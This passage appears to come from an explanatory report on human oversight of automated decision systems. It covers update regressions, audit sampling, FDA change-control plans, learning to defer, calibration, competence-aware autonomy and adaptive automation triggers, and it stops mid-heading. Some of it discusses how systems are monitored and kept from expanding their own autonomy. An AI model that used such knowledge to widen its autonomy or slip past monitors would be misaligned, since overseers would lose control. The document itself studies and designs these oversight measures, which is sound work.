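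Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that software could check in the operator's place. The most obvious is the new model's confidence in its answer. They tested this on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, ranking the answers from least to most confident. When they included only questions they knew the old model had answered correctly, a new error ranked above a retained correct answer 82 to 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance, when they ranked all the questions without that knowledge, as a hospital that does not know the right answers would have to.

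They then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Gains were limited because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the warning sign after seeing the results, so a live system might do worse.

### Comparing two versions on stored cases

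An organisation can often find new errors more directly by running both versions on the same stored cases. If each case has one right answer, the versions will disagree wherever there is a new error, so reviewers can skip the cases where the versions agree. In the dosing example, the new version corrects 70 old errors and makes 40 new ones. If its other 30 errors are the same as before, doctors need to review only 110 of the 1,000 cases to find all 40 new errors.

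This makes a large comparison practical, but it cannot reveal errors where both versions give the same wrong answer. The stored cases may also not resemble today's patients if the inputs have drifted. In open-ended work such as writing code, two different answers may both be right, so reviewers will have many more disagreements to check. The hospital should keep the test cases away from the developer, who might otherwise train on them.

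### Errors that nobody labels

Checking a system's answers requires correct answers to compare them with. As long as doctors approve every dose, their corrections provide a steady but imperfect supply, which shrinks once the software acts alone.

Suppose that a system receives 10,000 cases a month, handles 9,000 alone and passes the 1,000 hardest to people. The organisation then has human answers for only those 1,000. If the system would have been right on 80 per cent of them, it was probably right more often on the other 9,000, but nobody can tell how much more often. Some failures will become obvious, such as a severe overdose, but if a dose is slightly too low, the patient may just seem slow to recover.

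The next retraining can make this worse. A model trained only on the 1,000 hard cases may improve on those but lose accuracy on the easy ones, which nobody is checking. If the developer adds the easy cases to the training data and treats the system's own decisions on them as correct, the new version learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

The remedy is to have a person decide a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone, without seeing the system's answers. Checking only the cases on which the system had low confidence is not enough, because a model can be wrong with high confidence. When Sheng and Lu used confidence to choose 10 per cent of the HumanEval problems after one update, their selection caught none of the new errors. In the dosing example, a random audit of 60 of the 800 unchecked patients would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error by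 the new version.

### What an audit costs

The time needed for reviews depends on the failure rate that the organisation wants to rule out. If each review takes 10 minutes, 300 reviews a month take 50 hours, and finding no failures supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 reviews and 500 hours, a third of the time people would need to decide all 9,000 cases. If a system handled 90,000 cases a month on its own, 3,000 reviews would take only about 3 per cent of the time people would need to decide them all. Small organisations therefore have to review a larger share of their cases for the same assurance, and it may be sensible for several hospitals that use the same version on similar patients to pool their audits.

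A smaller audit can still detect a serious decline. Suppose the approved failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the hospital lowers the system's level of autonomy if 300 reviews find two or more failures. The hospital will lower the level about 80 per cent of the time if the rate has risen to 1 in 100, and about 4 per cent of the time if it has not risen.

An organisation can also audit some groups more heavily, as long as it weights the errors it finds when estimating the overall error rate. If it reviews 1 in 10 high doses and 1 in 100 of the others, it counts each error found among the high doses as about 10 errors and each one found among the others as about 100.

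Checking some decisions takes more than labour, because people can learn the right answer only if the system does not act. When software blocks a payment as fraudulent, for example, nobody learns whether the customer would have disputed it. To find out, the bank would have to let a random few of the suspicious payments through and accept the losses. A hospital could not ethically withhold a treatment just to test its software, so it would need to rely on expert review.

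### Planned changes under the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the agency before releasing a significant change to a device, which is slow when the developer intends to retrain the model regularly. In December 2022, Congress added a section to the law that lets manufacturers ask for permission in advance to make specified changes, using a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI-enabled devices. This guidance is non-binding, and the current version dates from August 2025.

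The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, and whether software or people will put them into effect. It also specifies whether every device will change in the same way or whether some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the criteria that the new version has to meet, fixed in advance.
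- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same patient population and accepting images from another make of scanner. Continuous learning is possible in principle, but the FDA treats it as more complex and suggests limiting what the automatic updates may do.

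A predetermined change control plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use, or most changes to its indications for use, which describe the condition it is for and the patients it serves. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, which covers a separate draft for devices in general, gives as examples a change that needs new clinical data and one that adds a patient population. A plan probably could not allow a pump authorised to recommend doses to start delivering them by itself, since that would change what the device is for.

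If a retrained version misses its criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A significant change is likely to need a new submission if the plan does not cover it or the manufacturer makes it without following the protocol. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

This approach sets the tests before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer cannot choose criteria that suit the version it has already built. But it works only as well as those criteria. If the only requirement were higher overall accuracy, the dosing software with 93 per cent accuracy would pass. The manufacturer could add a limit on new errors, but it may not know which recommendations the doctors in a particular hospital have stopped checking. The hospital knows this or can find out, so it should run its own comparison before it lets the new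 version act alone.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use labelling to tell users that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use, and to describe each change when they make it. Doctors need to know where the new version fails. A notice that accuracy has risen from 90 to 93 per cent could make matters worse by encouraging them to check less.

### The level after an update

If the old version still works acceptably, the safest course is to keep using it at its existing level of autonomy while the new version runs alongside it without authority to act. This delays the benefits of the update but avoids having to lower the level of autonomy. It is impossible if the supplier withdraws the old version, so a buyer should try to secure a period of overlap in the contract.

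| Situation | Level of automation |
|---|---|
| The new version meets the original standard in every group, with no unacceptable rise in errors where nobody checks | Keep |
| It meets the standard for some groups of cases only | Keep for those groups, lower for the rest |
| It replaces the old version before testing is complete | Lower until retested |
| Inputs have moved beyond the tested range, but accuracy there is unknown | Restrict to the tested conditions |
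| Audits or outcomes show that an unchanged model has become less accurate | Lower, then retrain and retest |
| The model has learned beyond the limits set for it | Return to the last approved copy, or lower |

In the dosing example, the hospital might keep the new version at the old level of autonomy for patients of normal weight, once it had tested the new version on enough of them. For underweight patients, the new version would only recommend doses. The hospital should tell the doctors about the new weakness before the switch, and ask them to check a wider range of cases for the first few weeks.

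An urgent repair is harder to handle. If the old version has a dangerous fault and the new one is untested, neither should run at the former level of autonomy, and the hospital may have to put doctors back in charge of every dose until it has test results for the new version. A better version should not gain more autonomy automatically, although the improvement may justify a new trial.

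## Deciding case by case whether the system or a person acts

A standing level limits what a system may do, but a system allowed to act alone need not do so in every case. The hospital in the earlier examples could let its dosing software set most doses and pass the rest to a doctor. Passing a single case from the system to a person is called deferral. The hospital could fix some deferrals in advance, for instance by having a doctor set the dose for every underweight patient. It could also have the software estimate the probability that each patient's dose is wrong, and defer when that probability is too high.

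### The rejection rule

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. A program that declines more often makes fewer errors but leaves more cases for someone else. The best trade-off comes from declining whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold, which depends on the cost of declining relative to the cost of an error. If a person takes over the declined cases, the cost of declining includes that person's mistakes. The system should then defer when

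*p* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *q* is the probability that the person is wrong, *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of a review. If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and doctors are wrong 3 per cent of the time, deferring costs an average of 2 + (0.03 × 100) = 5. The software should defer when its probability of error exceeds 5 per cent. If the hospital ignored the doctors' mistakes, it would set the threshold at 2 per cent and send doctors many cases that the software handles better.

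The doctors' 3 per cent error rate has to be measured on the kind of cases they will receive. If doctors are wrong on 3 per cent of all patients but on 10 per cent of the difficult ones, and the software defers only the difficult ones, the threshold should be 12 per cent.

The same reasoning applies when the answer is a number and errors vary in size. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that consulting an expert is then worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee.

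### When people can review only some of the cases

A threshold of 5 per cent may produce more reviews than the doctors have time for. The table shows an invented set of 10,000 cases and the saving per case when a doctor decides instead of the software.

| Software's error probability | Cases | Expected software errors | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,500 | 65 | −4 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | −1 |
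| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 3 |
| 15% | 600 | 90 | 10 |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | 25 |

Errors would cost 41,500 if the software decided every case, and the total cost would be 50,000 if doctors did. With a threshold of 5 per cent, doctors decide 2,000 cases and the total cost falls to 22,500.

If doctors have time for only 1,000 cases, they should review the ones with error probabilities of 15 and 30 per cent. This raises the threshold to 8 per cent and the total cost to 25,500. One more review would save 3, so the hospital can get the right threshold by acting as if each review cost 5 instead of 2. With time for only 400 reviews, the threshold would be 15 per cent and one more review would save 10. A manager can compare these savings with the cost of extra staff time.

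The hospital can rank all 10,000 cases and defer the top tenth to doctors only if the cases can wait. If each patient needs a dose immediately, the hospital has to set the threshold from past cases, and doctors will receive more deferrals than they can handle on a day with unusually many difficult cases.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

The rule depends on the model's estimates of how likely it is to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its estimated probabilities match what happens. For example, it should be wrong in about 8 of every 100 cases where it estimates an 8 per cent chance of error. An organisation can check this by grouping past cases by estimated probability and counting the errors in each group.

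Poor calibration can be expensive. If the software states a 2 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 patients but gets 80 of them wrong, the rule still assigns all 1,000 to the software, at a cost of 8,000. Doctors could have decided the same cases for 5,000. A developer can often correct this without retraining the model, by using a separate set of cases with known answers to convert the stated 2 per cent into 8 per cent.

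Calibrated estimates can still be useless for choosing which cases to send to a doctor. The software in the table makes 415 errors in 10,000 cases. If it stated a 4.15 per cent chance of error for every patient, it would be calibrated but would never defer. Calibration across a whole population can also hide a group for which the software does badly. If the software states a 4 per cent chance of error for each of 900 adults and 100 children, and is wrong for 18 of the adults and 22 of the children, the overall figure is correct. But the error rate for children is 22 per cent, so they should all go to a doctor.

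Confidence is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. A classifier divides its confidence among the answers it has learned. If it has learned only "mole" and "melanoma", it has to label a photograph of a burn as one or the other, possibly with 99 per cent confidence.

Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, shows why. It gives each input a score *z*, which measures how far the input lies from the boundary between two categories, and converts the score into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. An input can lie very far from the boundary just because it is far from everything in the training data, so the model can be most confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on.

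Correcting the calibration on familiar cases does not solve this. The hospital needs a separate check that sends cases outside the tested conditions to a doctor, however confident the software is. The check will miss some unfamiliar inputs, so the hospital still needs its random audits.

### Learning where the person is right

Doctors are better at some cases than others, which a single human error rate does not capture. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) account for this variation with a method they call learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

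With the costs used above, suppose that the model is wrong on 30 per cent of these cases and the doctor on 40 per cent. Deferring costs 42 per case, while letting the model answer costs 30. For another kind of lesion, the model might be wrong 4 per cent of the time and the doctor only 0.5 per cent. Deferring then costs 2.5 instead of 4, so the doctor should decide even though the model's error rate is below the general threshold of 5 per cent. The method only chooses between the model and the doctor. For a kind of melanoma that both get wrong as often as in the first example, the clinic should probably order a biopsy.

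Training minimises the cost of the final decisions, whoever makes them. With a charge for each review, and with symbols slightly simplified from those of Madras and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

total loss = Σ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *s*ᵢ × (ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ) + *c*)]

For case *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, *a*ᵢ is the model's answer and *d*ᵢ is the person's decision. The function ℓ gives the loss from a wrong answer, *c* is the loss added by a review, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise. The total loss therefore comes from the model's errors on the cases the system keeps, and from the person's errors and the reviews on the cases it defers. If the person's expected loss were the same on every case, each deferral would add the same expected loss and this would reduce to the rejection rule.

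Madras and colleagues trained such systems in two ways. The first method keeps an existing model and sets two thresholds on its score. For example, if the penalty is 100 for missing a cancer, 10 for a false alarm and 5 in total for deferring, the system should answer "no" when the probability of cancer is below 5 per cent, answer "yes" when it is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. This is easy to add to a working model, but it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if the doctor is good at one case and bad at the other. The second method trains a network to produce both an answer and a probability of deferral, which can depend on everything the network receives about the patient.

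They tested the method on partly artificial data with three kinds of simulated decision-maker: one highly accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. Learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, less biased or both. These results show that the method can exploit patterns in human errors, but not whether real doctors' errors are regular and stable enough for a model to learn.

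### A loss that a computer can minimise

The total loss is hard to minimise directly, because moving a case from the model to the person changes it in a sudden jump. Neural-network training works by making small adjustments and needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, provided a smooth substitute. It treats "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the ordinary ones. In its simplest form, the loss on one training case is

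loss = −log *P*(correct answer) − *r* × log *P*(defer)

where *r* is 1 if the person was right on that case and 0 if the person was wrong. The loss falls when the model gives more weight to the correct answer, and also when it gives more weight to deferring on cases that the person got right.

If the model's best answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the doctor has a 90 per cent chance, the fully trained system weights answering and deferring in the ratio 70 to 90, so it defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule for deferring. The simple form above adds no penalty for a review, but their general method can include such penalties and others.

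Consistency guarantees less for real models, because their flexibility is limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this loss and several later ones lack a guarantee called realizable *H*-consistency. Minimising these losses may fail to find a model that would make no errors in combination with the expert, even when a developer could train one. A hospital should therefore test the combined decisions on new cases and not rely on the proof.

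### The record that training needs

Each training case needs the information the model will receive, the person's decision and the correct answer. The person should have decided without seeing the model's answer, but with any extra tests or records they would have in practice. The correct answer has to come from another source. For a doctor's diagnosis, this could be a biopsy or a panel of other doctors. If the developer treats the doctor's own decision as correct, the doctor will appear never to make a mistake, and the system will learn to defer to the doctor far too often.

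Such records are expensive because an expert has to decide every training case, including the easy ones. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a developer can consult experts on far fewer training cases and still get a good deferral rule. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. A pooled record may still be inaccurate for an individual doctor, and it will go out of date as staff change or gain experience.

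Once the system is in use, doctors decide only the cases it defers. If it wrongly learns that they are poor at some kind of case, it will stop sending them those cases and so collect no evidence that could correct the error. Random audits can supply that evidence if the same doctors do them and someone else establishes the correct answers.

### Several experts with limited time

The loss above adds a penalty for each review but does not limit the number of reviews. A developer with one pool of reviewers can raise the penalty until the system defers the right number of cases on average. When there are several experts, each with their own limit, it can be a mistake to send every case to the person most likely to be right.

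Suppose Dr Ahmed is wrong on 2 per cent of heart cases and 4 per cent of kidney cases, while Dr Brown is wrong on 3 and 10 per cent. Dr Ahmed is better at both, but if 100 cases of each kind arrive and each doctor can take 100, Dr Ahmed should take the kidney cases. The two doctors would then make about 7 errors in total, compared with 12 if they swapped.

Alves and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assigning cases within individual workload limits, using estimates of each expert's errors from past data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead learns who is good at which cases during the work, while respecting each person's long-run limit. This could help with new staff, who have no record, though the system has to send them some cases before it can estimate how good they are.

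Reviewers can be overwhelmed for an afternoon even when a long-run limit is met. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore models deferred cases as a queue for experts, so the penalty for deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a review takes 10 minutes and six cases are ahead, the next patient waits an hour. If an hour's delay does harm worth 4, the earlier threshold rises from 5 to 9 per cent while the queue is that long. It should arguably rise further, because each new case also delays those that arrive after it.

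### Competence-aware systems

Learning to defer suits separate decisions, such as diagnoses, but a robot or a car makes a sequence of connected decisions. A person can also help such a machine in ways other than taking over. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that chooses a level of autonomy together with each action. Its main example has four levels.

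| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or refuses before the action | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or no response |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The designers begin by listing the levels the system may use for each action in each situation, a list Basich and colleagues call the autonomy profile. It works like a separate standing level for each combination. A car might need supervision to turn left at a busy junction but drive alone on an empty motorway. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with tight limits where a failure could do serious harm, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility.

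As it runs, the system records each of the person's responses and uses them to predict the next one. The prediction can also depend on the previous level, because a driver who was already watching may react differently from one whose attention the car has just requested.

The planner then looks for the way to reach its goal with the lowest total cost, counting the ordinary cost of each action, any cost of using a particular level of autonomy, and the cost to the person. In one experiment from a later paper, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), manual driving costs the person 10, while supervision costs 1 plus another 10 if the person overrides the car. With a predicted override probability of 20 per cent, supervision has an expected cost of 3, less than that of manual driving. The car can also change its route, and in that experiment it learned to avoid the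 centre of Amherst, Massachusetts, where it would have needed more help.

Unsupervised driving requires no effort from the person, which gives the planner an incentive to use it wherever the profile allows. To stop the planner from expanding its own autonomy, Basich and colleagues require a person's permission before it tries a level outside the profile, and it can request only a level next to one it already has. For instance, a car that drivers rarely override in daylight and light traffic could request permission to drive unsupervised in those conditions, while keeping its old limits at night.

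### What the convergence proof assumes

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as the cheapest level for each situation and action, given full knowledge of how the person responds. They prove that the system will eventually settle on that level everywhere, whatever it first predicts about the person's responses, if several conditions hold:

- The person's responses follow fixed probabilities. Occasional mistakes are allowed, but standards must not keep changing.
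- The system goes on receiving feedback about every combination of situation and action.
- The system can reach the best level from its starting levels through steps that the person would permit.

These conditions are hard to meet. A car may meet a rare situation only once in years. Retraining the driving software also changes its abilities, so people's past responses may no longer predict their future ones. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to become stable as they get to know a system, but only if its abilities stay the same.

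The proof also does not establish whether the person's judgement is correct. As Basich and colleagues acknowledge, a person who underestimates the system will keep it at a lower level of autonomy than its performance warrants. Overestimating the system is more dangerous. In the 2022 navigation experiment, a simulated person allowed unsupervised driving once the probability of an override fell below 15 per cent. Suppose that a car makes a mistake in 20 per cent of manoeuvres and an inattentive driver catches half of them. The override rate would be only 10 per cent, and the car would qualify for unsupervised driving because the driver missed the other half. An organisation should therefore use independent evidence of errors, as well as overrides, to decide what a system may do unsupervised.

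### Experiments with simulated people

The 2020 paper tested a simulated robot that delivered packages on a campus. At first the robot had to ask before crossing a road or opening a door, or leave the action to a person. As it repeated one journey, its use of the four levels changed as follows.

| Share of actions at each level | First journey | Journey 25 | Journey 100 | Journey 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
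| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By journey 150 the robot chose the best level in almost all the situations it could still encounter, after about 275 responses from the simulated person. It was right in only about 90 per cent of all possible situations, because it had stopped visiting many of them. When its destinations varied, it came close to 100 per cent across the whole campus, but needed 450 journeys and about 375 responses. A simulated car passing an obstacle reached almost 90 per cent with fewer than 60 responses.

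The 2022 paper varied how consistent the simulated person was. A simulated person who gave the intended response 80 per cent of the time had to give roughly twice as many responses as more consistent ones before the car settled on the right levels. In the paper's experiments, the best level was always either unsupervised driving or full human control. Verified and supervised operation helped the car learn, but the experiments did not test whether it could recognise when one of those levels was the best permanent choice for a task.

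Basich and colleagues also analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype car. The drivers responded to different things, and none of the 11 features the system recorded strongly predicted when either would step in. The largest correlation was about 0.55 in magnitude, and most were much smaller.

Missing information like this can make sensible feedback look random. A robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them will receive both approval and refusal for doors that look identical to it. Basich and colleagues added a method that searches for an unused feature, such as a car waiting behind, that would explain the responses. In simulations of three drivers with different habits, the method let the car choose the right level in all or nearly all the situations it visited, after fewer than 50 responses. Without the method, the car often handed over full control unnecessarily.

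Predicting overrides more accurately does not always make a system better at judging safety. A driver may take over because the driver behind is impatient, even when waiting is the safe choice. The system would then learn to hand over control in response to social pressure, although it could have waited safely by itself.

### Testing a model of the person before use

Competence-aware systems learn from people during operation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a method that instead learns a model of the person at the design stage and uses it to work out when automation should intervene. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment.

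Their example is a driver following another car. They ran a detailed computer simulation of human thinking with different gaps to the car in front. A learning algorithm then condensed the simulation's responses into a simple model with 13 states and 52 transitions. They combined this with models of the two cars and of sensor errors, and treated the result as a game in which the automation has to prevent a collision whatever the other parts do within their rules.

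The resulting controller has three modes. It normally accepts the driver's choice of speed, warns the driver if the risk rises, and brakes if the danger becomes critical. The controller can therefore override the driver, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the competence-aware car.

This approach can reveal an unsafe division of control before anyone drives the car, whereas a competence-aware system may have to make mistakes to learn where it needs help. But the guarantee holds only while the driver behaves like the 13-state model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues planned to test the controller against the full simulation and refine the driver model after each failure, but had not run that full cycle or tested the controller with real drivers. Their driver model is also deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same sequence of gaps, while the two safety drivers in the prototype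 car differed from each other.

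## Switching between high and low automation during operation

A mode change moves a whole function, such as setting doses or steering, between the system and the operator for minutes or hours, whereas deferral passes one case to a person without changing the system's mode. A hospital might let a pump's software deliver doses by itself for most of a shift, but only recommend them while a sensor is giving doubtful readings. Switches during the shift cannot give the software more autonomy than the standing level the hospital has authorised.

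### Who may switch

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the mode, as a driver does by turning cruise control on and off. In adaptive automation, the system changes the mode, as a car does when it brakes because the driver has not. In mixed-initiative automation, either the operator or the system can change it. A system can also detect that a switch is due and prompt the operator, who makes the switch or declines it.

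Some systems in use give one party the authority to reduce automation and another the authority to restore it. For example, the monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running model in 2026 can pause a session by itself, but only the user can decide to continue.

### What can trigger a switch

A system that switches modes, or prompts an operator to do so, needs a trigger. The table lists five kinds.

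| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task events | The number of aircraft in a sector passes a set limit | Assumes that the event is equally demanding for every operator |
| Measured performance | The operator misses signals or responds slowly | Reacts only after performance has fallen |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity or heart rate suggests overload | Needs sensors, and often calibration for each person |
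| Self-report | The operator rates their own workload | Interrupts the work, and the rating may be wrong |
| The model's uncertainty | The estimated chance of error stays high over many cases | The model may be confident and wrong |

An operator's performance is hard to measure when the system does nearly everything, because the operator produces few responses to judge. Performance is therefore least informative as a trigger for switching modes when automation is high, which is also when the operator's attention is most likely to drift.

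Of the triggers in the table, only the model's uncertainty concerns the system's ability to do the work, while the others concern the operator or the situation. A pump might therefore need two triggers, one for when the nurses are overloaded and one for when the software is working outside its tested conditions.

### A control loop on a search robot

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a switching system for a robot that searches buildings. In the low-automation mode, the operator drives it with a joypad. In the high-automation mode, the operator clicks on a destination and the robot drives there. The switching software repeats five steps:

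1. It measures how much more slowly the robot is moving towards its destination than it would with a complete map and perfect sensors.
2. It averages this error over recent readings and compares the average with a threshold.
3. If the average is too high, it changes the mode.
4. It announces the change with an alarm, a synthetic voice that names the new mode, and a message on the screen.
5. It restarts the average and waits a couple of seconds before it can switch again.

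The average gives the newest reading a weight of 6 per cent:

*E*ₜ = 0.06 × *e*ₜ + 0.94 × *E*ₜ₋₁

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error and *E*ₜ is the average after including it. The error cannot exceed 0.1 metres per second, because the robot cannot change its speed by more than that in one step. A single reading of 0.1 raises the average from 0 to only 0.006, and the threshold is 0.07. If the robot stays stuck, the average passes the threshold at the twentieth reading, so only a long stop triggers a response.

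Chiou and colleagues set the weight and the threshold using recordings from an earlier experiment in which operators had switched modes as they pleased. They tried many combinations and kept the one that best reproduced when the operators had switched. In a pilot test, however, this version switched far too often.

Fuzzy logic replaced the fixed threshold, and can treat an error as partly medium and partly large. An added rule prevents switching while the robot is reversing, because an operator who is backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the destination but is doing the right thing.

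One remaining weakness is that a large error shows only that whoever is driving is making poor progress, not that the other would do better. If an obstacle blocks the only doorway, the software may pass control back and forth without helping.

### Rapid cycling and how to prevent it

Rapid cycling is repeated switching between modes within a short time. Montgomery (2001) notes in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* that it makes operators less sure who is doing what.

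Noisy measurements are a common cause of unnecessary switching. Suppose a system takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above 70 on a scale of 100, and returns it when the workload falls below 70. Readings of 69, 71, 68, 72, 69 and 71 would cause five switches, although the workload has barely changed. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning the task than for taking it over. If the system takes over above 70 but returns the task only below 50, the same readings cause one switch.

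The gap between the thresholds also has to allow for the change in workload that the switch causes. If the system takes over a task and lowers the operator's workload by 30 points, an operator at 75 drops to 45. That is below the return threshold of 50, so the system returns the task, the workload climbs back to 75, and the cycle repeats, even with perfect measurements. Lowering the return threshold to 40 would stop the cycle, because the gap would then be as large as the drop in workload.

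If a retrained version of the software takes more work off the operator than the old one did, a gap that used to prevent cycling may become too small. The organisation should therefore recheck the switching thresholds after an update, even if the new version is more accurate.

A minimum dwell time, during which the system must stay in its current mode, limits the harm from poorly chosen thresholds. With a dwell time of five minutes, the system can switch no more than 12 times an hour, but a useful switch may come up to five minutes late. The dwell time should therefore apply only to routine switches that the system makes, so that operators can take control immediately and the system can still react to an emergency.

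Another remedy is to switch only when a problem persists. Montgomery tested this with 18 students working in a fictional plant. They kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels, reset gauges that rose too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. Only the gauge task could run automatically. In some conditions, the computer automated it, or signalled the student to do so, as soon as performance crossed a threshold. In others, performance had to stay beyond the threshold for two consecutive updates of the display.

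Waiting for the second update raised the average score from 1,377 to 1,577 points, although students dealt with slightly fewer of the high gauge readings (91.5 per cent instead of 93.1). The scoring exaggerates the benefit, because students earned points for gauges they reset by hand but none for those the computer reset. The emergency shutdowns, which occurred when a reservoir went far outside its limits, are better evidence. When students worked against a time limit, harder conditions led to more shutdowns with the threshold alone, but to no significant increase with the delay added.

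### Returning a task to the operator for a while

An operator who only watches reliable automation may stop noticing its errors. One remedy is to hand the task back briefly and then automate it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with three simulated flight tasks, one of which, watching the engines, could run automatically. According to Montgomery's summary, they used a performance criterion to decide when to return the engine task to participants for a brief period. Participants then detected more errors than when the task stayed automatic throughout.

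Montgomery does not report how large the improvement was or how long it lasted. The result supports temporarily returning a task to manual control as a remedy, but an airline could not use it to decide how often to do so or for how long.

When performance was poor, the system gave participants more to do in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment but gave students less to do in Montgomery's experiments. Both responses are reasonable, because people can miss signals for opposite reasons. They may be too little involved when watching automation, or overloaded when doing three tasks by hand. A rule triggered by missed signals therefore has to depend on the current mode and workload as well.

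### Switching on brain signals

Physiological triggers are meant to detect overload or inattention before performance suffers. Two studies of air traffic control used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested 12 students finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, so that the software could learn how that person's brain activity differed between them and set a personal threshold. The software distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of 75 per cent.

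During the test, the software averaged its workload estimate over 30 seconds. When the estimate passed the threshold, the software hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, and highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. It did not take over control of the traffic, so the students remained in the low-automation mode throughout. The software raised the level of automation in the information-gathering stage but not in the stage of choosing an action.

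Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. The display aids came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part. In the hard part, the EEG measure of workload was lower with the aids available than without them. Students also responded faster relative to the number of aircraft they handled, though this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Their own ratings of workload did not differ significantly.

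The experiment compared EEG-triggered aids with no aids, but not with aids that stayed on all the time or that came on when traffic passed a set level. Traffic in each scenario was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five, so a trigger based on the number of aircraft might have turned the aids on at about the same time as the EEG trigger did.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, a controller with too little to do, in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (2019). They tested 14 professional Italian controllers in two 45-minute scenarios based on traffic at Munich airport. In one, the system stayed in a high-automation mode and resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. In the other, the software checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been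 low, it switched to a low-automation mode, in which controllers had to resolve conflicts themselves and the screen highlighted aircraft they had neglected.

| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in EEG vigilance score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Share of time with low vigilance, judged by EEG | 60% | 39% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 38 | 43 |

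The difference in self-rated workload was not statistically significant. Eye tracking gave some support to the EEG results because controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario.

Di Flumeri and colleagues used the first five minutes of a monotonous session as the software's example of high vigilance, and during those minutes they asked each controller two questions about the traffic. The low-automation mode also displayed questions about the traffic on the screen. The software may therefore have partly detected that controllers were answering questions, rather than that they were watching the traffic more closely.

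According to the abstract, performance measures also supported the system, but the team reports in the discussion that it could not measure performance because full automation required no actions from the controllers. The experiment also had no scenario in which the mode changed at random times, so it cannot rule out that any break from monotony would have helped, whether or not EEG determined the timing. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a spin-off of Sapienza University of Rome, and also took part in the 2016 study, so the two results are not independent.

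### When the triggers conflict

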